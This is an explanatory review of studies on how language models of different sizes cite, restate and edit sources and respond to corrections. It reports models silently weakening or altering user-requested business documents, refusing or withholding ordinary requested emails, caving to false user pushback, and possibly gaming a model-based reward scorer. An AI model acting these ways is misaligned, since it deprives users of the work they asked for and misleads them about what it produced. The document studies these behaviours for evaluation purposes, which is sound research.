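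Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, compared citations across sizes within two families. Their models answered questions about tables and had to list, for every step of their reasoning, the cells that supported it. Training had two stages. The models first imitated 900 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which taught them the output format. They then practiced on 500 questions, producing eight attempts at each, and a program rewarded the better attempts with the score

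R = R_answer + 0.3 × R_valid + 0.5 × R_support + 0.2 × R_brevity + R_format

R_answer measures overlap with the right answer, R_valid checks that the cited cells exist, R_brevity penalizes citing too many cells, and R_format subtracts a point if a program can't parse the output. For R_support, a separate language model estimates the probability that the contents of the cited cells imply the reasoning step. The table gives this support score on 500 test questions, along with answer quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

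| Model | Support, untrained | Support, after imitation | Support, after both stages | Answer quality, after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.040 | 0.149 | 0.847 | 0.524 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.946 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.086 | 0.234 | 0.977 | 0.619 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.015 | 0.269 | 0.735 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.006 | 0.288 | 0.972 | 0.647 |

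After training, support rose with size in both families, and the two largest models had almost the same score. But training mattered more than size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher on support after both training stages than the 8-billion-parameter one did after imitation alone. The untrained models scored so low partly because many of their replies had the wrong format, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could identify the right cells.

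The same model provided the training reward and scored the final test, so the trained models may have learned to raise its scores without citing better. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this and call for human evaluation. They argue that the problem is limited because support collapsed when they removed the reward for it, but that would also happen if the models had been exploiting the scorer. Some trained models reduced their reasoning to a single step. A short step that only restates a cell could earn a high support score without showing how the model reached its answer.

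Removing the reward cut citation support from 0.977 to 0.117 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.972 to 0.031 in Llama 3 8B, but answer quality barely changed, going from 0.619 to 0.635 and from 0.647 to 0.638 respectively. Answers and citations thus depend little on each other, so a larger model's better answers don't guarantee that its citations support them.

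## Restating a source without changing it

A question about a match report usually depends on one fact. If a user asks who scored, a model can answer correctly even if it would get the date or venue wrong. To summarize the report correctly, it has to get all of these right. Suppose a model states each fact correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It answers 98% of single questions correctly, but only 67% of its 20-fact summaries are free of errors (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

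A request to restate a whole text also doesn't identify which part of the source matters, as a question would, so the model can replace the source's wording with more likely wording in any sentence, including ones the user would never have asked about. The larger models that replaced "prios" with "priors" in the Resisting Correction task made this kind of mistake in a single sentence. Such changes are hard to catch in a long document because people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the source.

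### Compressing a text and rebuilding it

The widest comparison of model sizes on this problem comes from *When Less is More* (2026), a study by researchers at Baidu and three universities. They tested a form of compression that makes long prompts cheaper to process. It uses two language models:

1. The *compressor* processes a segment of 256 tokens, followed by a few extra positions. Its last layer produces a list of numbers at each of those positions, and these lists are the *memory tokens*.
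2. The *decoder* receives only the memory tokens and has to write out the original segment word for word.

At a compression rate of 4, each segment becomes 64 memory tokens. At 16 it becomes 16, and at 64 it becomes only 4. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ log P(token of this segment | earlier tokens, Z) − Σ log P(token of the next segment | earlier tokens, Z)

where Z stands for the memory tokens. The first sum rewards rebuilding the segment, and the second rewards predicting what follows it. Training changed the compressor and a small converter between the two models but left the decoder alone. The compressors were five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and four Llama 3.2 models (1 to 90 billion). In the main tests the decoder was always the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

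The researchers looked for two kinds of error. In *knowledge overwriting*, the model replaces a fact in the source with one it has stored, so a white strawberry becomes a red one. In *semantic drift*, the model keeps the words but changes the relation between them, so "the doctor called the nurse" becomes "the nurse called the doctor".

To measure overwriting, the researchers compressed passages with altered facts, taken from FaithEval and a set built by Xie and colleagues, and asked questions about the altered facts. To measure drift, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 20 questions per text about details such as who did what to whom and which noun a qualifier applies to. They also compared the rebuilt text with the original using BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the results at a compression rate of 16.

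| Compressor | BLEU | Altered facts kept | Relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

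The 90-billion-parameter Llama compressor scored higher on BLEU than the 3-billion one (0.86 versus 0.81), but it kept only 65% of the altered facts, compared with 82% for the smaller model. Losing a fact barely lowers BLEU because the metric weights all words equally. If a compressor reproduces a 200-word text but changes "white" to "red", its BLEU score is still about 0.99.

Middle-sized compressors often did best, though small ones nearly matched them at the lower compression rates. At a rate of 4, all the Qwen3 compressors up to 8 billion parameters kept 83% or 84% of the altered facts, while the largest kept 74%. The middle sizes led clearly only at a rate of 64, where the 4-billion-parameter model kept 62% and both the smallest and the largest kept 52%.

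### How far the compression result reaches

The questions probably exaggerate how often the compressors make errors on ordinary text, because the researchers removed easy examples from the question sets, so the questions come from harder texts than the BLEU scores do. At a rate of 4, the largest Llama compressor had a BLEU score of 0.97, which corresponds to two or three changed words in a 200-word text, yet it got 41% of the questions about relations in web text wrong. The researchers chose which examples to remove by running the Qwen3 compressors, which could also have distorted the ranking of the Qwen3 models. However, the Llama compressors were not used in the selection, and the larger ones also did worse.

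Tests on existing question sets also support the trend. On the multi-step questions of Musique, scores measure word overlap with the right answer, out of 100. A model scored 33.3 with the full text and 9.1 with no text. With text processed by the smallest Qwen3 compressor, it scored 24.1, keeping 62% of the benefit of the full text. With the 32-billion-parameter compressor, it scored 14.6 and kept 23%. The score fell with every increase in compressor size.

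A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 compressor did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one on the questions about altered facts and relations, even when paired with a decoder of its own size. The larger compressor's worse results therefore don't seem to come only from having to pass its memory tokens to a much smaller decoder.

The training settings are harder to rule out. Every size used the same learning rate, and a rate that suits a small model may not suit one a hundred times larger. The researchers varied the balance between the two parts of the loss, but they report the results only for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter compressors, which had no great problem already. In the Llama family, the decline begins with the two larger models, which are versions built to process images, with the image component removed by the researchers. Qwen3 has no such change in model type, yet its performance also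 drops, mostly between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

The proposed cause is that larger compressors store a broader gist of a text and preserve its exact wording less firmly. Effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the memory tokens use, rose with compressor size. Beyond an early stage of training, higher rank was associated with keeping fewer altered facts. The decoder was also less certain of the next source word when it worked from a larger compressor's memory tokens than from a mid-sized one's. Discarding the weakest directions improved accuracy somewhat, which is better evidence than a correlation, but discarding more of them damaged the text. *When Less is More* presents these measurements as diagnostic, not as a full causal account.

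In these models, the decoder had to rebuild 256 tokens from as few as 4 lists of numbers, filling in plausible text where those lists lacked detail. A chatbot asked to repeat a paragraph can instead attend to each token in the prompt and copy it. The result is a good reason to test large compressors before using them to shorten documents, but it is much weaker evidence that a large chatbot will garble a text it has in full.

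### Summaries graded against their source

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, runs a public leaderboard of how often models add unsupported claims when they summarize. The current version, introduced in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sports to law. Vectara instructs the model to use only the passage, without inference or internal knowledge, and to keep the summary to at most a fifth of the original length.

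Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. A summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of such summaries. Refusals don't count against a model, so Vectara also reports how often each model produced a summary.

The most capable models did not do best in the early results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightest models, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

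Those are reasoning models, which could plausibly do worse here because a model that works through an article before summarizing it may write down inferences and then include them in the summary, which the prompt forbids. But the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro differs from Flash-Lite in generation and presumably in size. DeepSeek-V3.2 did far better than DeepSeek-R1, but it is also a newer model. A fair test would compare summaries from one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

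Summary length could also explain much of the difference between models. The score applies to a whole summary, so a longer one has more chances to fail. If 1% of a model's sentences contain an unsupported claim, about 5% of its 5-sentence summaries will fail and about 14% of its 15-sentence ones. A model that wrote three times as much could look almost three times as unreliable, even with the same error rate per sentence. Vectara records average length but doesn't adjust the rate for it.

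The detector makes mistakes too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper from Vectara itself, cites the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for developing FaithJudge, in which a language model grades summaries using human-labeled examples. Some flagged additions are also harmless. If an article mentions Paris and the summary calls it the French capital, the addition breaks the rule but misleads no one. Larger models know more such facts, so a strict detector may penalize them for additions that many readers would accept.

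Google DeepMind's benchmark, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), tests longer answers by asking models for detailed responses based on a document in the prompt. It has 1,719 examples, about half of them private, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The tasks include summarizing, rewriting and answering questions, but not creative writing or mathematics.

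Judges first decide whether a response is eligible, meaning that it adequately addresses the request, and then whether the document supports it. The eligibility check prevents a model from scoring well with one safe sentence, which would do well on Vectara's hallucination rate. The judges were three models from different companies, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using several judges should limit the effect of any bias toward their own companies' writing, though Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the wider FACTS benchmark and that a Google model leads it.

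Gemini 2.0 Flash, again from one of Google's lighter lines, led the first results with 83.6%. That doesn't establish a trend with size, and progress between generations is hard to measure on either leaderboard. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the grounding test with the same prompts but different judges, so a change in score may come from the judges. Vectara replaced its articles with harder ones, and hallucination rates rose as a result.

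Both leaderboards check what a model adds to a source more closely than what it leaves out. A summary that omits an exception may mislead even if the source supports every sentence. Editing tests come closer to measuring such losses, because everything in the document except the requested change should stay the same. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, from Microsoft Research, tested 19 models on long sequences of edits in 52 professional fields, including crystallography and music notation. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

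Weaker models damaged the text more on this task, unlike in the compression study. The damage also grew with the size of the document and the length of the interaction. Even a model that corrupted only 1.4% of the remaining intact text at each step would reach 25% corruption in 20 steps.

### Changing a requested document without saying so

A model can also alter a text because the user's request conflicts with its trained preferences. For example, a manager might dictate the terms of a contract and receive a draft with a gentler penalty clause. This differs from a knowledge conflict because no fact in the model's memory contradicts the request, but in both cases the output departs from what the user supplied, and the user may not notice.

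*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured this with 145 lawful business requests, such as writing negotiated payment terms or a personnel policy. Each of 15 models received every request, for a total of 2,175 runs. A model passed if it wrote what the user had requested or kept its suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. It failed if it weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user.

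| Model | Silent changes, of all requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| 13 non-Claude models, pooled | 5.8% |

The pooled figure includes Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol. The other 11 models averaged about 4.5%. The Claude figures are, if anything, too low, because they count incomplete runs as having no silent change. Among complete runs, the rates were 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2.

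The two Claude models changed legal requests most often, in 70.8% of cases, compared with 19.9% for the other models. They changed about two thirds of requests in human resources, health care operations and finance, where the others changed 5% to 7%. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of the changes over four turns, 75.4% of the challenges produced an admission that it had substituted its own judgment. These admissions are weak evidence of why it made the changes, since a user's accusation may be enough to produce one.

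AlShikh has a commercial interest in the result. MIT Technology Review's *Waseem AlShikh* identifies him as chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer, which sells AI software to businesses and develops its own Palmyra language models. Writer's *Humans in the loop* describes the company as competing with larger models. Anthropic is therefore a rival, and Writer benefits from a finding that Anthropic's models disobey business users. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance. But deciding whether a draft has weakened an instruction takes judgment, so a replication by someone without a product to sell would be valuable.

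Other companies' models also do this. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) asked models to write up business decisions. In one scenario, the user wanted an email telling the board that the company would remain private. Of 90 responses, 9 carried out the decision cleanly, 45 withheld or refused to write the email, and 36 wrote instead that the company was pausing its stock market listing. GPT-5.4 made that substitution in 13 of its 15 runs and withheld the email in the other two. In a second scenario, about rehiring someone, most of the changes the researchers examined softened the message but kept the central decision.

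GPT-5.4's result is far worse than the 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol in AlShikh's test. The newer model may be better, but the scenarios also differ greatly, and the rate on one set of requests is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

Size is a poor explanation for the gap between Claude and the other models. The companies don't disclose parameter counts, and their models also differ in post-training and in the conduct their developers aim for. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol made more silent changes than the average of the remaining models, which would fit a modest increase with capability. But both were far closer to that average than to Claude, and Fable 5.2, the stronger of the two Claude models, made fewer silent changes than Opus 5.5. The concentration of these changes in law, personnel and health care suggests learned caution about requests that might harm someone, which a developer could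 instill in a model of any size. Testing the effect of size would require giving the same 145 requests to several sizes of one company's models with the same post-training.

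## Corrections from users and tools, true and false

A document is usually in the prompt before the model answers, but a correction comes afterward, when the prompt also contains the model's answer. If that answer was wrong, the model can repeat the mistake by recalling it again or by copying it from the conversation, and the correction has to outweigh both.

### From a correction to a changed answer

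Suppose a user asks for a database command that removes inactive accounts, and the model writes one that would remove every account. The user replies, "That's wrong." To act on this message, the model has to complete four steps:

1. Recognize the message as a claim that its answer contains an error.
2. Locate the error, which here is a missing condition.
3. Change the answer by adding the condition, without breaking anything else.
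4. Keep the change, so that the condition is still there when the user asks for a longer version ten messages later.

A model's concession is poor evidence that it has changed its answer. When Lee (2026) challenged the open model OLMo-2 7B on exam questions in *Room to Reconsider*, the model opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only about a fifth of its correct answers.

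Models can also change an answer and then change it back. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes models that alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement in one conversation.

### Why acceptance takes two measurements

Users are sometimes wrong, so a model that completed all four steps every time would often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

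| | Valid correction (the model was wrong) | False correction (the model was right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model changes its answer** | Repairs the error, if the new answer is right | Gives up a right answer |
| **Model keeps its answer** | Repeats the error | Keeps a right answer |

Unless a test includes both valid and false corrections, a model can score well by always accepting corrections or by always keeping its original answer. Lee altered the internal state of Qwen3-4B while it answered without reasoning, which made it almost never change its answers. The share of right answers it gave up fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Its overall accuracy stayed the same.

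If a user objects to every answer, the change in accuracy is

change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it gives up. The objections help when a is below c / (c + k). In one of Lee's tests, Qwen3-8B had a c of 43.1% and a k of 12.6%, so the break-even point was about 77%. The model started at 70.5% and gained 3.8 points. A model that started at 90% with the same c and k would lose about 7 points, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. More accurate models therefore have to be better at telling valid objections from false ones just to break even. Real users probably object more often when the model is wrong, which makes accepting objections safer than the formula implies.

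### Ten rounds of feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested valid corrections under conditions that few users could provide. A model attempted a problem, and if it failed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution, but software masked the answer in its feedback. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in the prompt.

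The five models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. On all nine tasks, their accuracy leveled off below the target, which is the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the feedback, adjusted for feedback that was itself poor. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points short on problems from AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap is roughly five to seven problems.

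The failures on multiple-choice questions are the most surprising, because a model could solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt if it crossed off each rejected option. Instead, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Jiang and colleagues then had the Llama 4 models write 25 answers per round and discarded any that the models had already tried. This raised accuracy, but it remained below the target.

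They tested four possible explanations for the remaining errors:

- **Overconfidence.** On multiplication problems, the model's confidence in its first answer did not predict how much it improved.
- **Familiarity.** On PopQA, improvement had no consistent link with how often people viewed the Wikipedia pages of the subject and the answer.
- **Complexity.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
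- **Unusually hard questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of all the questions that at least one of them failed, the share that all three failed ranged from 0.7% on five-digit multiplication to 35.7% on AIME.

These results are evidence against any simple cause, though they don't rule out the first two in every case. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, answers given with less confidence improved somewhat more. Familiarity could also have two effects that cancel out, since it may make a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer but more likely to find the right one if it does reconsider.

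Another possibility is that the models tried to use the feedback and couldn't. OpenAI's o4-mini classified 63% to 100% of Claude's remaining errors, depending on the task, as failures to incorporate good feedback, which Jiang and colleagues call feedback resistance. But a model can also repeat an error after good feedback because it lacks the skill to correct it. That is a likely cause of the low scores on multiplication in base 16, where no model exceeded 20% accuracy.

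Some of the resistance to feedback may have been correct. For example, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It answered wheat, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, and gave the same answer again after the feedback rejected it without naming the expected crop. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key is open to dispute.

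Scout and Maverick give the closest comparison of sizes because they belong to the same generation and both use about 17 billion parameters for each token, though Maverick has many more in total. On AIME, giving detailed feedback instead of only saying that the answer was wrong raised accuracy by 33.3 points for Scout and 26.7 for Maverick, a difference of two problems. On GPQA, the gains were 13.1 and 10.6 points. Maverick had the highest final scores (73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA), so it probably gained less because it had fewer errors left to correct. Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6 points, but it comes from an older generation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer and more powerful models may be more receptive to good feedback, but these figures are not enough to tell whether that is true.

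### How specific the correction is

A user can tell a model only "that's wrong," or can also identify the error and how to fix it, as in "add a condition for inactive accounts." Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much locating the error and supplying the fix each help. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash then inserted one error into each answer, such as a swapped name, a reversed condition, or a missing detail like the one in the database command, and wrote feedback at three levels of detail.

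Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B revised the faulty answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the inserted error was gone. The table gives the share of errors fixed.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

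Qwen3-8B gained most from the last step, about 15 points, so it often couldn't work out the fix even when told where the error was. For Gemini, each step added about 3 points. The two less detailed levels were tested on a smaller sample of requests, so the differences between rows are approximate. Elsewhere, the paper gives lower figures for Qwen (42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix), but the gain is more than 30 points in both sets of figures.

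Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit far more from feedback. This is true in percentage points, but Qwen, the smaller model, also had far more errors left to fix. When given an explanation of the fix, Qwen corrected 62% of the errors it had missed without feedback, and Gemini corrected 68%. By that measure, Gemini, the stronger model, used the feedback at least as well.

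Gemini's advantage is clearer in the same calculation on real user conversations. Feedback raised its success rate from 70% to 89%, removing 63% of its failures, while Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%, removing 36%. However, the automatic checker agreed only weakly with a human on these conversations (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the inserted errors). The two models also come from different companies, and Gemini had written both the errors and the feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

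Researchers often score answers by having a model pick the better of two, but this method would have missed many of the repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried it with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, using cases in which a revision made with feedback had fixed the error and one made without feedback had not. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the repaired answer in 80.9% of Qwen's cases but in only 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without feedback were probably also hard for the closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro to detect. Such preference scores could therefore understate the value of corrections most for the strongest models, because no much stronger model is available to judge them.

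### Failed tool calls that models repeat

Software can also correct a model. An AI agent carries out tasks by writing tool calls, short commands that other software runs. If a call fails, the agent's software usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt and lets the model try again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record made six small models more likely to repeat the failed call.

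The measure is the change in the log-probability of writing exactly that call again. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by e, or about 2.7. Across the six models, the failure record raised the log-probability of the failed call by 17.38 nats on average, multiplying its probability by about 35 million. The factor is so large because the call is a whole string of tokens that was extremely unlikely beforehand. Per token, the rise was about 1.03 nats, or a factor of 2.8.

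Two other measures better indicate what an agent would do. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced the exact failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

To find the cause, Gumaan compared three prompts: one without the failed call, one with the call and a neutral acknowledgment, and one with the call and its error message. The rise from the first prompt to the second measures copying, because the neutral reply doesn't report whether the call worked. The further change with the error message measures the effect of its meaning:

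total rise = rise from copying + rise from meaning

If the models used the error message as intended, the last term would be strongly negative.

| Model | Total rise (nats) | From copying | From meaning | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0% |
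| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 27% |

Copying accounts for 83% of the average rise. (In Gumaan's figures, the two parts don't add up exactly for Qwen3 and Llama.) The error message made repetition slightly more likely still, perhaps because it names the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second test, on faulty Python programs, the error messages helped slightly, but copying had a far stronger effect.

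Almost all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family, so the average of 19% is a poor guide to small models in general. Gumaan created the failed calls by editing correct ones, for instance by changing the format of a date, so that every model faced the same failures. None of the models would have written these calls unprompted. An agent's own mistakes are more probable from the start, so their probability has less room to rise, but the agent may repeat them more often.

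Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and almost all exact repeats. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not help. Deleting the failed attempt altogether made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then received the same prompt that had led to the failure.

Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Within the SmolLM2 family, the rise shrank from 23.9 nats in the smallest model to 13.9 in the largest. Nearly all of that decrease came from weaker copying, while the effect of the message's meaning hardly changed. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan offers these numbers as a warning against extrapolating, and notes that anyone with the hardware could run the test cheaply on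 larger models.

### False corrections and model size

Early studies, including those by Perez and colleagues (2022) and Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), found that larger models agreed with users more. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) summarize this work as showing that sycophancy increased with size and with training on human ratings. Most of this research used questions of opinion, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily an error, so it is weak evidence about how models respond to false statements of fact.

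On factual questions, newer tests have had nearly the opposite result. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,600 questions. They asked each question alone, with a right answer suggested by the user, and with a wrong one. The smallest model had 1 billion parameters, and the largest was Llama 4 Maverick.

Every model was more accurate when the user suggested the right answer and less accurate when the user suggested a wrong one. Averaged across models and topics, wrong suggestions changed 19.5% of the answers that were right without a suggestion to wrong ones, and right suggestions corrected 52.8% of the wrong answers. Larger models gave up fewer right answers. In most model families, but not Mistral's, they also made better use of right suggestions. These trends were strongest between 1 and 10 billion parameters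 and then leveled off.

Seo and colleagues write that larger models resist errors better but do not recover better. The claim about recovery covers only cases in which the model is wrong and the user suggests another wrong answer. Model size had no consistent link with how often the model still found the right answer in these cases. The models also had to reply with a word or phrase and no reasoning, which gave them little chance to find it.

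The wording of the suggestion also mattered. The largest drop in accuracy, 29 points, came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" when X was wrong. A model could reasonably read this as a request to report what the group thinks. Claims of expertise made little difference.

Some wrong suggestions were also nearly right. One of the questions on which models most often switched to the suggested answer was what kind of creature a water moccasin is. Snake, viper and reptile are all possible answers, so a model that switches from one to another may be marked wrong without having accepted anything false.

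Aamir and Bin Adil had five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three Llama models answer trivia questions, then challenged the answers with four kinds of objection, each worded five ways. The smallest Qwen model gave up right answers five times as often as it corrected wrong ones. This ratio fell with every increase in size, to 0.7 at 14 billion parameters. In the Llama models it fell from 3.6 at 1 billion parameters to 1.0 at 8 billion. Aamir and Bin Adil had predicted that objections would do more harm than good at every size.

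The repair part of this ratio rests on little data. The researchers kept only questions whose first answers a simple text match had marked correct, so a first answer counted as wrong only if a second grader then marked it wrong. For Qwen2.5 7B, at most 36 of 381 first answers did. In a check of 200 answers, the second grader marked 14 wrong that a human considered right, so some apparent repairs may have started from answers that were already right.

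They also looked for a direction in each model's internal state that separated cases where it would give up a right answer from cases where it would keep it. They found a usable one in the models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with up to 3 billion. Removing it from Qwen2.5 7B lowered the rate at which the model gave up right answers by 4.8 points, or about a quarter. Removing the one in Llama 3.1 8B had no detectable effect. Larger models may thus have a more distinct internal signal for giving in, even though they give in less harmfully overall.

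The length of a model's reply can change the apparent effect of model size. Lee asked models MMLU questions and responded to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write either 96 or 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer.

| Model | Token limit | Right at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
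|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96 | 54.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

With short replies, larger models gave up more right answers but also corrected more wrong ones. Measuring only the right answers they gave up would suggest that sycophancy rises with size. With long replies, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were almost identical on both measures. The 8B model gained less accuracy only because more of its first answers were right.

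Lee ran the models in a compressed 4-bit form, which could have affected individual results. In the study by Aamir and Bin Adil, switching to 16-bit arithmetic changed about one label in ten. Neither study included a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

### Pushback against commercial models

Comparisons of light and full versions of commercial models have given conflicting results. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a simulated student's mention of a right or wrong answer generally swayed the mini and nano versions of OpenAI's models much more than the full ones. But it also swayed GPT-4.1 more than the older and less capable GPT-4o. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) found the reverse pattern in two other families on science questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted misleading users better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did better than one with 72 billion.

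Models that are good at a task can still be misled by wrong suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models with such suggestions and found only a weak link between their reasoning scores and how well they resisted. The most damaging suggestions came with a wrong solution written by another strong model. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these solutions, while Gemini 3 Flash resisted best.

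The strongest recent models are good at defending correct work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) uses problems from statics, the branch of engineering that deals with forces in structures at rest. A student presents a correct solution but insists that it is wrong, and the model should confirm that it is correct. GPT-6 Astra did so in 96.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%. Five models in the table confirmed correct work more often than they solved the problems themselves.

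| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.0% | 73.0% |

Models' scores varied more for resisting the student than for solving the problems, so ability explains only part of the result. A model that approved all work would score 100% on this test, which is why the benchmark also measures error detection.

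Older models did worse under a different kind of pressure, false objections to their answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on whether statements were truthful or deceptive, then challenged their answers with false objections. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points in all six. Changes from right to wrong answers were about three times as common as changes from wrong to right. On deceptive statements, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% for OpenAI's o3 and from 45% to 22% for Anthropic's lighter Claude 3.5 Haiku.

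In November 2026, a report on climate information by UNESCO and University College London drew wide attention to false pushback from users. The models tested answered about 90% of climate questions accurately in English (Euronews, *Can you trust AI on climate?*, 2026). Under sustained pressure, their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points, and about eight in ten concessions came at the first disagreement (Das, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, 2026).

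These figures can't show whether larger models resisted pushback better. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report names and scores all 33 models it tested on climate knowledge but gives no separate results for the 15 in the pushback experiment. That experiment also challenged only correct answers.

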